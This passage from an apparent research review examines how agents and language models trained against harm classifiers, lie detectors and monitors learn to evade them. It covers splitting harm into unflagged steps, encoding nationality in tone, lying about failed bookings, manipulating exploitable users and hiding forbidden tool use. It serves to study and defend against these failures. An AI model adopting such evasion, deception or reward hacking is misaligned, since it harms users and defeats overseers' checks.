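Making a reward model larger seems to help, though not reliably. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models held up better under the same optimization. Zhang and colleagues cite that work for the opposite conclusion, but its fitted curves don't support that reading. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the tokens raised the average score given by the 1.5-billion-parameter judge from 0.305 to 0.924, but raised the average from a 7-billion-parameter judge in the same family only from 0.320 to 0.377.

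The other 7-billion-parameter judge resisted this search, and its scores fell. But it gave a perfect score to an empty promise to solve the problem, so resistance to one kind of search is evidently a poor guide to resistance to another. Tiwari and colleagues didn't train a model against the larger judge from the first family, so they have no direct comparison of judge sizes under reinforcement learning.

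A larger judge may recognize the wrong itself more reliably. The weight of 1.1 was right for a classifier that scored each feature separately, but if a judge can already tell from the rest of the sentence that keeping the change was wrong, the kindly word adds little information and should get less weight. Where the judge is unsure about the act, though, the word still predicts the label in its training data, and greater size is no reason to expect the judge to ignore it. Borderline acts are also the ones that a single cue can move past the threshold.

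## Harm spread over several steps

An agent with no control over wording can still avoid a classifier's penalty by spreading a harm over several acts. The classifier scores one act at a time, f(cₜ, aₜ), where cₜ is the context at step t and aₜ is the act. Harm often depends on the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and acts in an episode:

H(c₁, a₁, c₂, a₂, …, c_T, a_T)

Scoring acts one by one loses nothing if H is a sum of separate harms that the classifier recognizes. It fails when harm accumulates from portions that each score below the threshold, or when steps that are harmless alone do harm in combination. Jiminy Cricket provides little evidence about either failure, because Hendrycks and colleagues gave moral labels to individual actions. A harm that arises only from a sequence counts there only if one of its steps has a label.

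### Emptying a store in small portions

Suppose a village keeps 1,000 units of grain in a shared store, and the classifier flags any withdrawal above 60 units. The agent earns 10 points for emptying the store and loses 15 for each flag, so taking everything at once leaves it with a net loss of 5 points. But if it takes 50 units twenty times, the classifier flags nothing and the agent keeps all 10 points.

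Lowering the threshold makes the sequence longer. With n takings and a discount of β = 0.99 per step, the first taking has a Q-value of 10 · βⁿ⁻¹.

| Flagged above | Takings needed | Total penalty | Q-value of the first taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 20 of 50 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 25 units | 40 of 25 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 10 units | 100 of 10 | 0 | 3.7 |

In a 100-step episode, the agent can't finish once the threshold is below 10 units. At that threshold, the classifier also flags a family that takes 11 units for its own use.

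A judge that reads the running total doesn't have this problem. If it flags every withdrawal that brings the agent's total above 200, the agent loses at least 15 points for a reward of 10, however it empties the store. But the designer has to know in advance to count grain, and the count has to continue across episodes and include other agents working for the same owner.

The agent can evade the classifier without planning to. Q-learning passes the value of the final 10 points back to the first taking, as it does in any rewarded sequence, and no step carries a penalty that would cancel that value. The agent must first reach the reward by chance, which is easy here because taking 50 units at every other step empties the store within 40 steps. A scheme that requires twenty particular acts in a fixed order would be much harder to find.

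### Harmless steps that do harm together

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines a kind of sequence in which a check approves every action in its immediate context, but the sequence as a whole violates a safety rule. In the paper's example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. A running total wouldn't help here because there is no quantity to add up.

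A judge whose context shows where the summary came from can recognize the email as a leak. The problem therefore comes partly from what the context cₜ leaves out, as well as from scoring acts one at a time. A classifier given only the command, like the one in Jiminy Cricket, can't detect the leak. A judge given only the last five steps misses a file the agent opened ten steps ago. In the grain example, that judge would count at most 250 units.

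Measured gains from more context are small. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge caught 58% of rogue behaviour when it read only the current step, 62% with the five preceding steps and 60% with the full history. *StepShield* attributes the two-point drop to irrelevant early steps, but a difference that small may be noise.

Dhodapkar and Pishori compared such judges with a monitor that keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses this record to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. The test used 72 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on simulated office tasks.

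| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 38 | False alarms, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading one step | 20 | 13 |
| Judge with the last three steps | 22 | 16 |
| Running-state monitor | 36 | 4 |

The experiment can't show how much tracking state contributes, because the monitor had two other advantages. The rules that define its states also define a violation, so an email counts as a leak even if the agent properly removed the private details. The monitor also knew the type of task. All the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in violations, compared with 3–4% of the others. A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task, without reading any steps, would have caught 97% of the violations across all 357 runs collected, with false alarms on 12% of the harmless ones. That is about as good as the monitor.

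### Rewarding each step by foreseen approval

A different remedy changes how the agent learns and leaves the judge's input alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps that were jointly necessary but individually insufficient. Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary Q-learning adds the discounted value of the best next act to the reward. MONA replaces that value with A, an overseer's estimate of how useful the act will be later, so the target becomes

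r(c, a) + A(c, a)

The overseer makes this estimate without observing what follows. In the grain example, the final 10 points no longer count towards earlier steps, so each of the first nineteen times the agent takes grain, it is rewarded only by the overseer's approval of that step. If the overseer sees no good reason to move the grain, the agent has no incentive to start.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards at each step. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code passed these tests and did badly on held-out ones. The model trained with MONA earned less reward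 in training but did better on the held-out tests.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's score fell sharply. The model had conveyed nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It praised the low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher whose expenses almost equalled her income, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little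 disposable income. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

This is the closest case here to harm getting past a judge that scores single steps, since the monitor had approved each summary. It is weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide things, because in one experiment Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinarily trained model still encoded nationality in the tone. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

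The third environment is a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent trained with a long horizon learns to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The fully short-sighted MONA agent pushes in one box, as intended.

### What foreseen approval costs and leaves open

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if A equals the true future value under that policy, and does at least as well as an expert if A equals the future value under the expert's policy, so the loss in performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Because of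 this loss, and because people could still detect most reward hacking in early 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time.

Letting the overseer observe outcomes to improve its foresight can bring the hacking back. When the researchers based approval for the loan summaries on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through sentiment.

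Exact approval is also hard to replace with a learned model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the released data that neural-network agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and never under MONA. He then trained classifiers to supply the approval. His best agent never blocked the camera either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. That run had 1,536 training steps, whereas the original had about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the hack, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval prevents hacking.

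A morality classifier would be an awkward source of approval for MONA, because it estimates whether an act is acceptable, not whether it will be useful later. MONA also removes only the incentive to set up a later reward, so the agent still has an incentive to repeat a small, unflagged harm that is rewarded immediately. If taking 50 units of grain earned half a point each time, the short-sighted agent would still empty the store.

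### Adding up future moral cost

In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) make the agent look further ahead for harm, whereas MONA limits how far ahead it looks for reward. They object that policy shaping applies a fixed penalty to an act regardless of what the act leads to. For example, if an agent can either steal a key now or break three doors later, policy shaping blocks the theft and steers the agent towards breaking the doors.

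Li and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the future moral cost C of an act, in the same way that a Q-value estimates future reward:

C(c, a) = h + β · C(c′, a′)

Here h is 1 if the act is immoral and 0 if not. Stealing the key costs 1, while the route through the doors costs β + β² + β³, or about 2.9. The agent then maximizes reward subject to a limit b on expected cost. Training does this by subtracting μ · C from the value of each act and adjusting the multiplier μ as it goes:

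μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − b))

where η is a small learning rate. The penalty grows while the expected cost is above the limit and shrinks once it falls below.

Li and colleagues tested the method on five Jiminy Cricket games, with three runs per setting. In three of the games, they compared the constrained agent with an unconstrained agent of the same type. The constrained agent behaved less immorally in all three, but it completed less of *Zork I* and *Witness* and about the same share of *Suspect*. Its immorality also depended less on the starting size of the penalty than a policy-shaping agent's did. Li and colleagues present this only as a comparison of sensitivity, and three runs in a few games are too few to show which method is better.

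The study's values of h came from the games' own labels, so it doesn't show how the method would work with an imperfect classifier. If a classifier supplied h, every harm it missed would add zero to the future cost. If an agent took grain twenty times and the classifier never flagged it, the future cost would be zero, as would the total penalty under reward shaping.

Adding up the raw scores instead of the flags would catch some of this. If a theft is split into twenty steps that score 0.2 each, the total is 4. But a hundred ordinary acts that score 0.04 each also total 4, so a limit low enough to stop the theft would stop any long episode. When the harm comes from a combination of steps, as with the leaked summary, each step may score no higher than ordinary work, in which case adding up the scores doesn't help.

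### Judging the whole trajectory

A judge could read the entire trajectory and score it once. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) used such a judge to train an agent and reports that access to the full trajectory, including the agent's reasoning, improved training. In one run, the judge preferred the first of two trajectories about 60% of the time. The order was random, so this added noise to the reward but no consistent bias.

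Judges become less accurate as trajectories get longer. On the longest quarter of trajectories in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points on individual steps and by 11 to 22 points at locating the first error. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Some judges had also learned to treat more tool use as more helpful, so an agent could raise its score by padding a trajectory with irrelevant tool calls.

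Training detectors on trajectories helps, but much less when they are tested on unfamiliar ones. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained detectors on a language model's internal activity while it read trajectories. Their best detector reached an average F1 score of 86.2 over six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the strongest open safety model. When they tested on each benchmark after leaving it out of training, the score was 65.7.

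Judging only the final result would shorten the input, but it discards the evidence in earlier steps. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching correct runs at the same rate, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. Each fault was in a single step, so the result doesn't extend to harms that arise only from a combination of steps.

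Labels for whole trajectories are also harder to collect than labels for steps. A thousand episodes of 100 steps could supply 100,000 step labels but only 1,000 trajectory labels, and someone has to read 100 steps to produce each trajectory label. The stories in ETHICS are too short to be a good substitute. Many trajectory labels also depend on single steps. *AgentDoG* (2026) calls a trajectory unsafe if at least one step is unsafe, and *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) requires at least one executed action that violates a rule. Under such definitions, harm from a combination of steps counts only if the labeller judges one of the steps in light of the others.

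This kind of rule also raises the false alarm rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the rule flags 63% of harmless 100-step episodes. At the Jiminy Cricket classifier's 10% error rate on harmless steps, it would flag 88% of harmless 20-step episodes.

### Finding the steps behind a bad verdict

If people reject a whole trajectory, the learning procedure still has to work out which steps to discourage. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, split trajectories into segments and give every step the label of its segment. A step's estimated probability of being safe is then

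p(safe) = d_good / (d_good + d_bad)

where d_good and d_bad measure how often the step appears in accepted and rejected segments. The system treats a step as unsafe if this falls below one half. Harmless steps that often occur near harmful ones therefore get flagged, and Chirra and colleagues can rule this out only for segments one step long. Shorter segments require more labels.

They also prove that, given enough feedback, the learned cost never understates the true cost. The proof assumes that each step is either safe or unsafe in itself, which is false when harm comes from accumulating or combining steps. Suppose people accept episodes in which grain is taken 4 times and reject an equal number in which it is taken 20 times. The system then estimates a 17% chance that any one taking is safe, and penalizes even the first. With the leaked summary, the system understates the cost instead.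 If reading the file appears in 30 rejected and 50 accepted episodes, and sending an email appears in 30 rejected and 70 accepted ones, both steps count as safe and the leak carries no penalty.

Avoiding both errors requires a cost that depends on what came before. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, train a network that carries a summary of the trajectory from step to step. It estimates the probability that no violation has happened yet as a product of one factor per step:

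P(no violation) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

Each factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the summary so far. In the grain example, the factors for the first four takings could stay near 1, and the fifth could be much lower. The network learns this only from accepted and rejected trajectories, without being given the size of each harm or how much people will tolerate.

Low and colleagues report that agents trained this way kept within the limits on 12 simulated control tasks. In the main experiments, the labels came from the simulators' own cost functions, so they followed a much more consistent rule than moral judgments would. The method also assumes that a violation can't be undone, so an agent that put the grain back would get no credit for it.

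A penalty at the end of an episode can train an agent in a simulation, but it comes too late to prevent harm when the agent is in use. *PASTABench* (2026) tests judges on timing by marking two points in each of 1,139 trajectories, the first visible sign of risk and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A judge has to raise the alarm before the second point to prevent the harm, so it must assess an incomplete trajectory.

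## Language models trained against a judge

A language model in repeated training can write its own text, try many versions, and carry what worked into the next round, which the game agents mostly couldn't do. Researchers have trained such models against a judge of harm or deception in three lines of experiment. None of the judges is a morality classifier in the strict sense, since none learned from human verdicts on described acts, but these experiments are the closest tests so far. The model learned to get past the judge in some of them and learned the behaviour the researchers wanted in others.

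### Training on the approval of simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes what a chatbot learns when its developer trains it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already received safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the chatbot on both with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only examples marked good or bad rather than pairs of answers to compare. They repeated the rounds until the ratings levelled off.

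| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
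| Politics | A user asks a loaded political question | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot showed almost none of it outside the advice setting. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too. The researchers built the incentives into the settings. The booking tool always fails, and a user who takes the harmful step in the advice setting has a good experience and gives higher ratings afterwards. The results therefore show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

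### When 2% of users reward harm

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into an exploitable group, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and a group who didn't. Notes on each user's character contained clues to the user's group, such as a description of the user as gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else.

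The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even without the word "gullible" in its notes. It learned faster in another run, where the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. They also gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the chatbot had to tell them apart from the conversation. With the population split evenly, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

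Harmful behavior that targets a small share of users is hard to find by sampling. If one user in fifty is treated harmfully, a reviewer who reads fifty random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

### Filtering the training conversations

Williams and colleagues then added a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, to screen the conversations before each round of training. They discarded any it classified as harmful, whatever rating the user had given. They tried a short prompt, a longer one with a list of principles, and a five-point scale on which they discarded anything above 2. In a fourth version they kept the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version did best in all four settings.

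A subtler harm replaced a crude one most clearly in the booking setting. The filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which also let it avoid admitting the error. The judge had the information it needed to notice this, since it could read the tool's error message and its prompt listed hiding errors as deception. In both this setting and the advice setting, harmful behaviour was still common among the conversations that passed the filter.

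In therapy talk and politics, the judge recognized the harm much better. The conversations that passed were far less harmful than the chatbot's average output, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies consistently. A likelier explanation than missed harms is that the borderline examples all favored the same kind of reply. If mildly encouraging replies count as good and discouraging ones as bad, a model can learn to encourage in general, even where any judge would object. A low miss rate on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless policy.

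GPT-4o-mini also supplied most of the harm measurements by answering questions about particular behaviours. In doing so, it identified some of the steering it had missed as a filter, so the filter's failure seems partly due to how the researchers had worded the filtering question. Any harm it missed in both roles wouldn't appear in the results.

Adding ordinary safety examples worked less well. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little.

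### What the standard tests showed

Developers might hope to catch such a chatbot with published tests. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests, which check whether a model changes its quiz answers or its feedback on a piece of work to suit the user's stated opinion. In a third test, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the toxic completions are counted.

The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original model. Some chatbots trained with added safety examples scored better than the original but still encouraged harm in therapy conversations.

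The behaviour also appeared outside the training prompts, since a chatbot trained in the advice setting lied about bookings too. The tests don't detect it because they don't include the situations that trigger it. Finding it requires examining conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't obtain.

### What is left to reward

The booking result follows from how the developer picks good examples in each round. Suppose a round has 160 conversations. The model falsely claims success in ten, which users rate 9, discourages the user from booking in another ten, which get 7, and admits the error in the other 140, which get 3. The developer rewards the ten best-rated conversations that pass the judge.

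| What the judge removes | The ten rewarded conversations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 false claims |
| Nine of the ten false claims | 1 false claim, 9 discouraging |
| All false claims | 10 discouraging |
| False claims and discouragement | 10 honest admissions |

In the third row, the judge classifies 150 of the 160 conversations (94%) correctly, yet every rewarded example is manipulative. Without the judge, the discouraging replies would have received no reward, because the false claims ranked above them. With a judge that catches both, the same procedure trains the model to be honest. The procedure rewards whichever behaviour ranks highest among those the judge lets through.

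*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar succession of exploits against a judge that assessed dialogue rather than morality. The model exploited a small judge through habits such as overlong replies and repetition. Better filtering and a reward based on length prevented some of the simpler exploits but introduced others. All of these exploits worked less well on a stronger model that the researchers had kept out of training.

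### A lie detector among the labellers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the accuracy of the judge, which was a lie detector. They built a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's instructions record that the app recommended unsuitable content to minors. The detector is a simple classifier trained on the language model's internal activity, using true labels for 5% of the examples.

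A simulated labeller then valued each truthful answer at 1, each lie the detector missed at 2 and each lie it caught at −1. Under the formula that converts these values into choices, the labeller prefers a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie to the truth 12% of the time (the paper prints 5%). Cundy and Gleave used the detector only for this labelling, then trained policies in two ways. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy learned directly from the labeller's choices. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy learned from a reward model trained on those choices.

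If the detector catches a share p of lies, the labeller prefers the lie in a fraction

0.73(1 − p) + 0.12p

of all pairs. This drops below one half once p exceeds about 38%. A policy that couldn't tell which lies would pass should therefore do better by being truthful with any detector above that level. The policies didn't behave that way.

| Training method | Lies the detector catches | KL penalty | Answers that were lies |
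|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | default | 93% |
| GRPO | about 70% | weak | about 90% |
| GRPO | about 70% | strong | close to 0% |
| GRPO | 95% | default | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | default | 15% |

With the 57% detector, the labels favoured the truth in 62% of pairs, but the policy lied in 93 of 100 test answers. Almost all of these answers scored below the detector's threshold. So the policy had learned the kind of lie that earned the higher reward, rather than simply copying the labeller's average preference.

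GRPO compares the scores of the model's own answers to each prompt, so the model can discover which lies succeed. With GRPO, the lying rate rose steeply to over 85% once the detector caught less than about 75% of lies. DPO trains on pairs of answers written in advance, so the model doesn't try out its own. DPO models lied in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, and the share rose only gradually as the detector got worse. Undetected lying would have scored highest for DPO models too, but they were more honest because their training gave them little chance to discover it.

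When the detector caught about 70% of lies, the KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, determined whether the policy became honest or evaded the detector. At 91% the penalty mattered much less, probably because the training data contained too few missed lies for the reward model to learn to reward them. That protection may be fragile, since the policy generally lied more at the same detection rate when Cundy and Gleave used a stronger reward model with access to the true rewards.

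GPT-4o labeled which test answers were lies, and its labels matched people's on 91% of a sample. Its errors could account for much of the 8% in the table, but not for the 93%. Many of the evasive policy's lies passed the threshold but still scored well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

### Larger models and an accurate detector

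The same group repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), with mostly encouraging results. They trained Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and held the KL divergence at about 0.15 for each. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Smaller Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

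Cundy and Gleave had worried that larger reward models would learn more readily that undetected lies are rewarded, and at detection rates of 80% or less, they did. But the larger policies lied less before reinforcement learning began, which more than offset this effect. The result for the largest model rests on few runs, and 14% is still about one answer in seven. Hollinsworth and colleagues also acknowledge that very aggressive training could change a policy more than their own training did.

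The detector's accuracy depended on whether it had learned from text similar to the answers it judged. If an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers used in training but the detector had learned from other models' answers, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers when set to catch a high share of lies. Qwen detectors trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of truthful answers while catching 90% of lies. In the tests with another dataset, the policies still ended up about as honest, even when the researchers treated every flagged answer as bad. But that dataset doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so the tests can't show what a policy loses when training penalizes truthful answers.

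A model rewarded for honesty can also learn a surface cue. The smallest Qwen model began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", and many of those answers were truthful.

Rewarding or penalizing a model more directly on a detector's score during training has also had mixed results. Cundy and Gleave cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which adding a sycophancy detector to best-of-n selection made answers less sycophantic. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Taufeeque and others in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with a deception detector learned to evade the detector, unless the KL penalty or the weight on the detector's penalty was large enough.

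### Fixed monitors for agents with tools

Agents that use tools, including frontier models, can cheat as well as lie. When the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated that the model could complete tasks 11.3 hours long if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours long if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

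Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tried to train three smaller models not to cheat. In a role-play, a user asks the agent about its hidden motive or mistake. In a search task, the agent can look up the answers in a forbidden source, and in a simulated shop it can use two forbidden shortcuts. The researchers first trained each model for reward alone, then added a penalty whenever a fixed monitor found deception. One monitor gave only a verdict, while another had to cite evidence, which a separate model checked.

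| Measure | Model | Reward only | Verdict monitor | Evidence monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | Gemma-3-4B | 93% | 87% | 60% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 77% | 80% | 22% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 31% | 80% | 97% |
| Use of forbidden source | Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 37% | 25% |
| Purchases made without cheating | Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 17% | 0% |
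| | Qwen3-4B | 2% | 16% | 14% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 77% | 81% |

Fixed monitors clearly succeeded with Qwen3-8B in the shop. The agent went from cheating about once per episode to almost never, and it learned to complete about four in five purchases by permitted means. The monitors partly succeeded in search. In role-play, however, the agent ended up much more deceptive when trained with the same two monitors than when trained on reward alone.

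Under the verdict monitor, deception in role-play fell at first and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that once one deceptive answer gets past the monitor, training reinforces it until it dominates. The later answers relied more on invented justifications and partial admissions than on plain concealment. In the search task, the monitors barely reduced Qwen3-4B's cheating but made the model hide it more often. The share of cases in which it used the forbidden source and presented the result as an ordinary search rose from 7% to 24% with the verdict monitor and to 49% with the evidence monitor. For Qwen3-8B, this share fell.

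These measurements are more independent of the judge than those for the user-feedback chatbots. The researchers counted forbidden tool use directly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in the training, assessed the role-play and agreed with people on 93.3% of 480 samples. Some of the role-play figures vary a lot, and the 22% has a standard deviation of 29 points. The fixed monitors were also baselines for a method in which the monitor keeps learning, so the researchers had less reason to make them perform as well as possible, though they report tuning each one.

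### Whether honesty can earn the reward

A fixed monitor's success may depend on whether the agent has an honest way to earn the reward. In the shop, the agent can find and buy the right product without the shortcuts. In the role-play, admitting a mistake tends to lower the score, so an agent facing a penalty gains more from a better excuse than from admitting the mistake. The booking chatbot was in a similar position because its tool always failed and users disliked being told so.

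However, having an honest way to succeed isn't enough by itself. Qwen3-4B could learn to shop without cheating, and it reached 80% when the monitor kept learning, but at most 16% with fixed monitors. To separate the two influences, researchers could keep the judge fixed and vary the reward for an honest answer. In the booking setting, for example, they could let the tool succeed half the time, or have users rate a candid report of an error as highly as a completed booking.

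## Limiting the search and scoring cautiously

A developer who can't collect better labels can still limit the damage from a judge's errors. Some remedies restrict how far the agent moves towards high scores, and others make the scoring more cautious. Developers can also check the trained agent with a second judge. Several of these methods reduce task performance somewhat.

### Penalizing distance from the starting policy

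The most common restriction is a KL penalty. Training maximizes the average of the judge's score minus a multiple of the policy's divergence from its starting point:

r(x, y) − κ · KL(π‖π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r/κ).

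In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely acts, the classifier flags 45 harmful ones and misses five. Suppose the five missed acts and 20 useful harmless acts each earn one point, and the other 930 harmless acts earn nothing. A large penalty rules out the flagged acts.

| KL penalty κ | Useful acts | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 16% |
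| 0.1 | 80% | 20% |

The agent performs four useful acts for every harmful act the classifier misses, whatever the value of κ. The KL penalty depends only on how likely an act was at the start, so it reduces both kinds of act equally. At κ = 1 the agent does little harm because it rarely does anything that earns reward.

A KL penalty can still determine the outcome, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. But Kwa and colleagues proved that it gives no guarantee when rewards are heavy-tailed.

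Early stopping limits the agent by ending training before true quality falls. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries and measured true quality with a larger reward model. With κ = 0.001, true quality collapsed. With κ = 0.01, it peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, while the training score kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have kept the gain, but finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the training score. Because the peak is in average quality, an agent may also be exploiting one blind spot before then, while its other answers improve.

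### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits each act separately. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to always choosing the highest-scoring act. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of acts that the designer trusts, such as the recorded behaviour of careful people. It ranks the acts by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

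Suppose a company has 10,000 records, all equally common, of how its staff recovered unpaid bills. The share of the bill recovered is spread evenly from nothing to all of it. Ten of the records involve threats, and all ten rank at the top because threats work. Each threat does harm worth 500, which the judge misses.

| Agent | Chance of a threat | Expected harm | Average share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
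| Copies the staff | 0.1% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 5 | 95% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 50 | 99.5% |
| Always picks the top act | 100% | 500 | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the agent picks any act at most ten times as often as the staff did. If D(a) is an act's probability in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer and c(a) its cost, which can't be negative, then

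Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The expected harm therefore rises at most tenfold, no matter which harms the judge misses. A KL limit is much looser. This quantilizer has a divergence of 2.3 nats from the base distribution, and another policy with the same divergence could threaten people 43% of the time. Best-of-n sampling has a cap similar to the quantilizer's, because an act can be chosen only if it is among the n draws.

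In this example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives up only 5% of the recoverable money. The loss is larger when success depends on rare acts, because the cap applies to good acts too. If one record in 10,000 contains a brilliant solution, the agent uses it at most once in 1,000 choices.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If the staff threatened one debtor in ten, a tenfold increase would allow threats every time. When the base distribution comes from a model trained to imitate people, its rare acts may be the model's mistakes, which no careful person ever made. The essay *when to use quantilization* assumes that teachers specifying a reward may forget some failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. It argues that no strategy can ensure good performance without this assumption. A classifier trained on clear wrongs could easily violate the assumption, for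 example by missing everyday rudeness.

Long tasks weaken the guarantee further if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a harm requires three independent steps, each with a 1% chance under the base distribution. If each step can become ten times as likely, the probability of the harm could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. Ranking whole plans would restore the tenfold limit, but the designer would then need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

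### Taking the worst of several scores

Developers can also leave the agent free and make the judge more pessimistic. In a worst-case ensemble, several reward models score each answer and training uses the lowest score. For morality classifiers, where a higher score means a worse act, the equivalent is

f(a) = max(f₁(a), f₂(a), …, fₘ(a))

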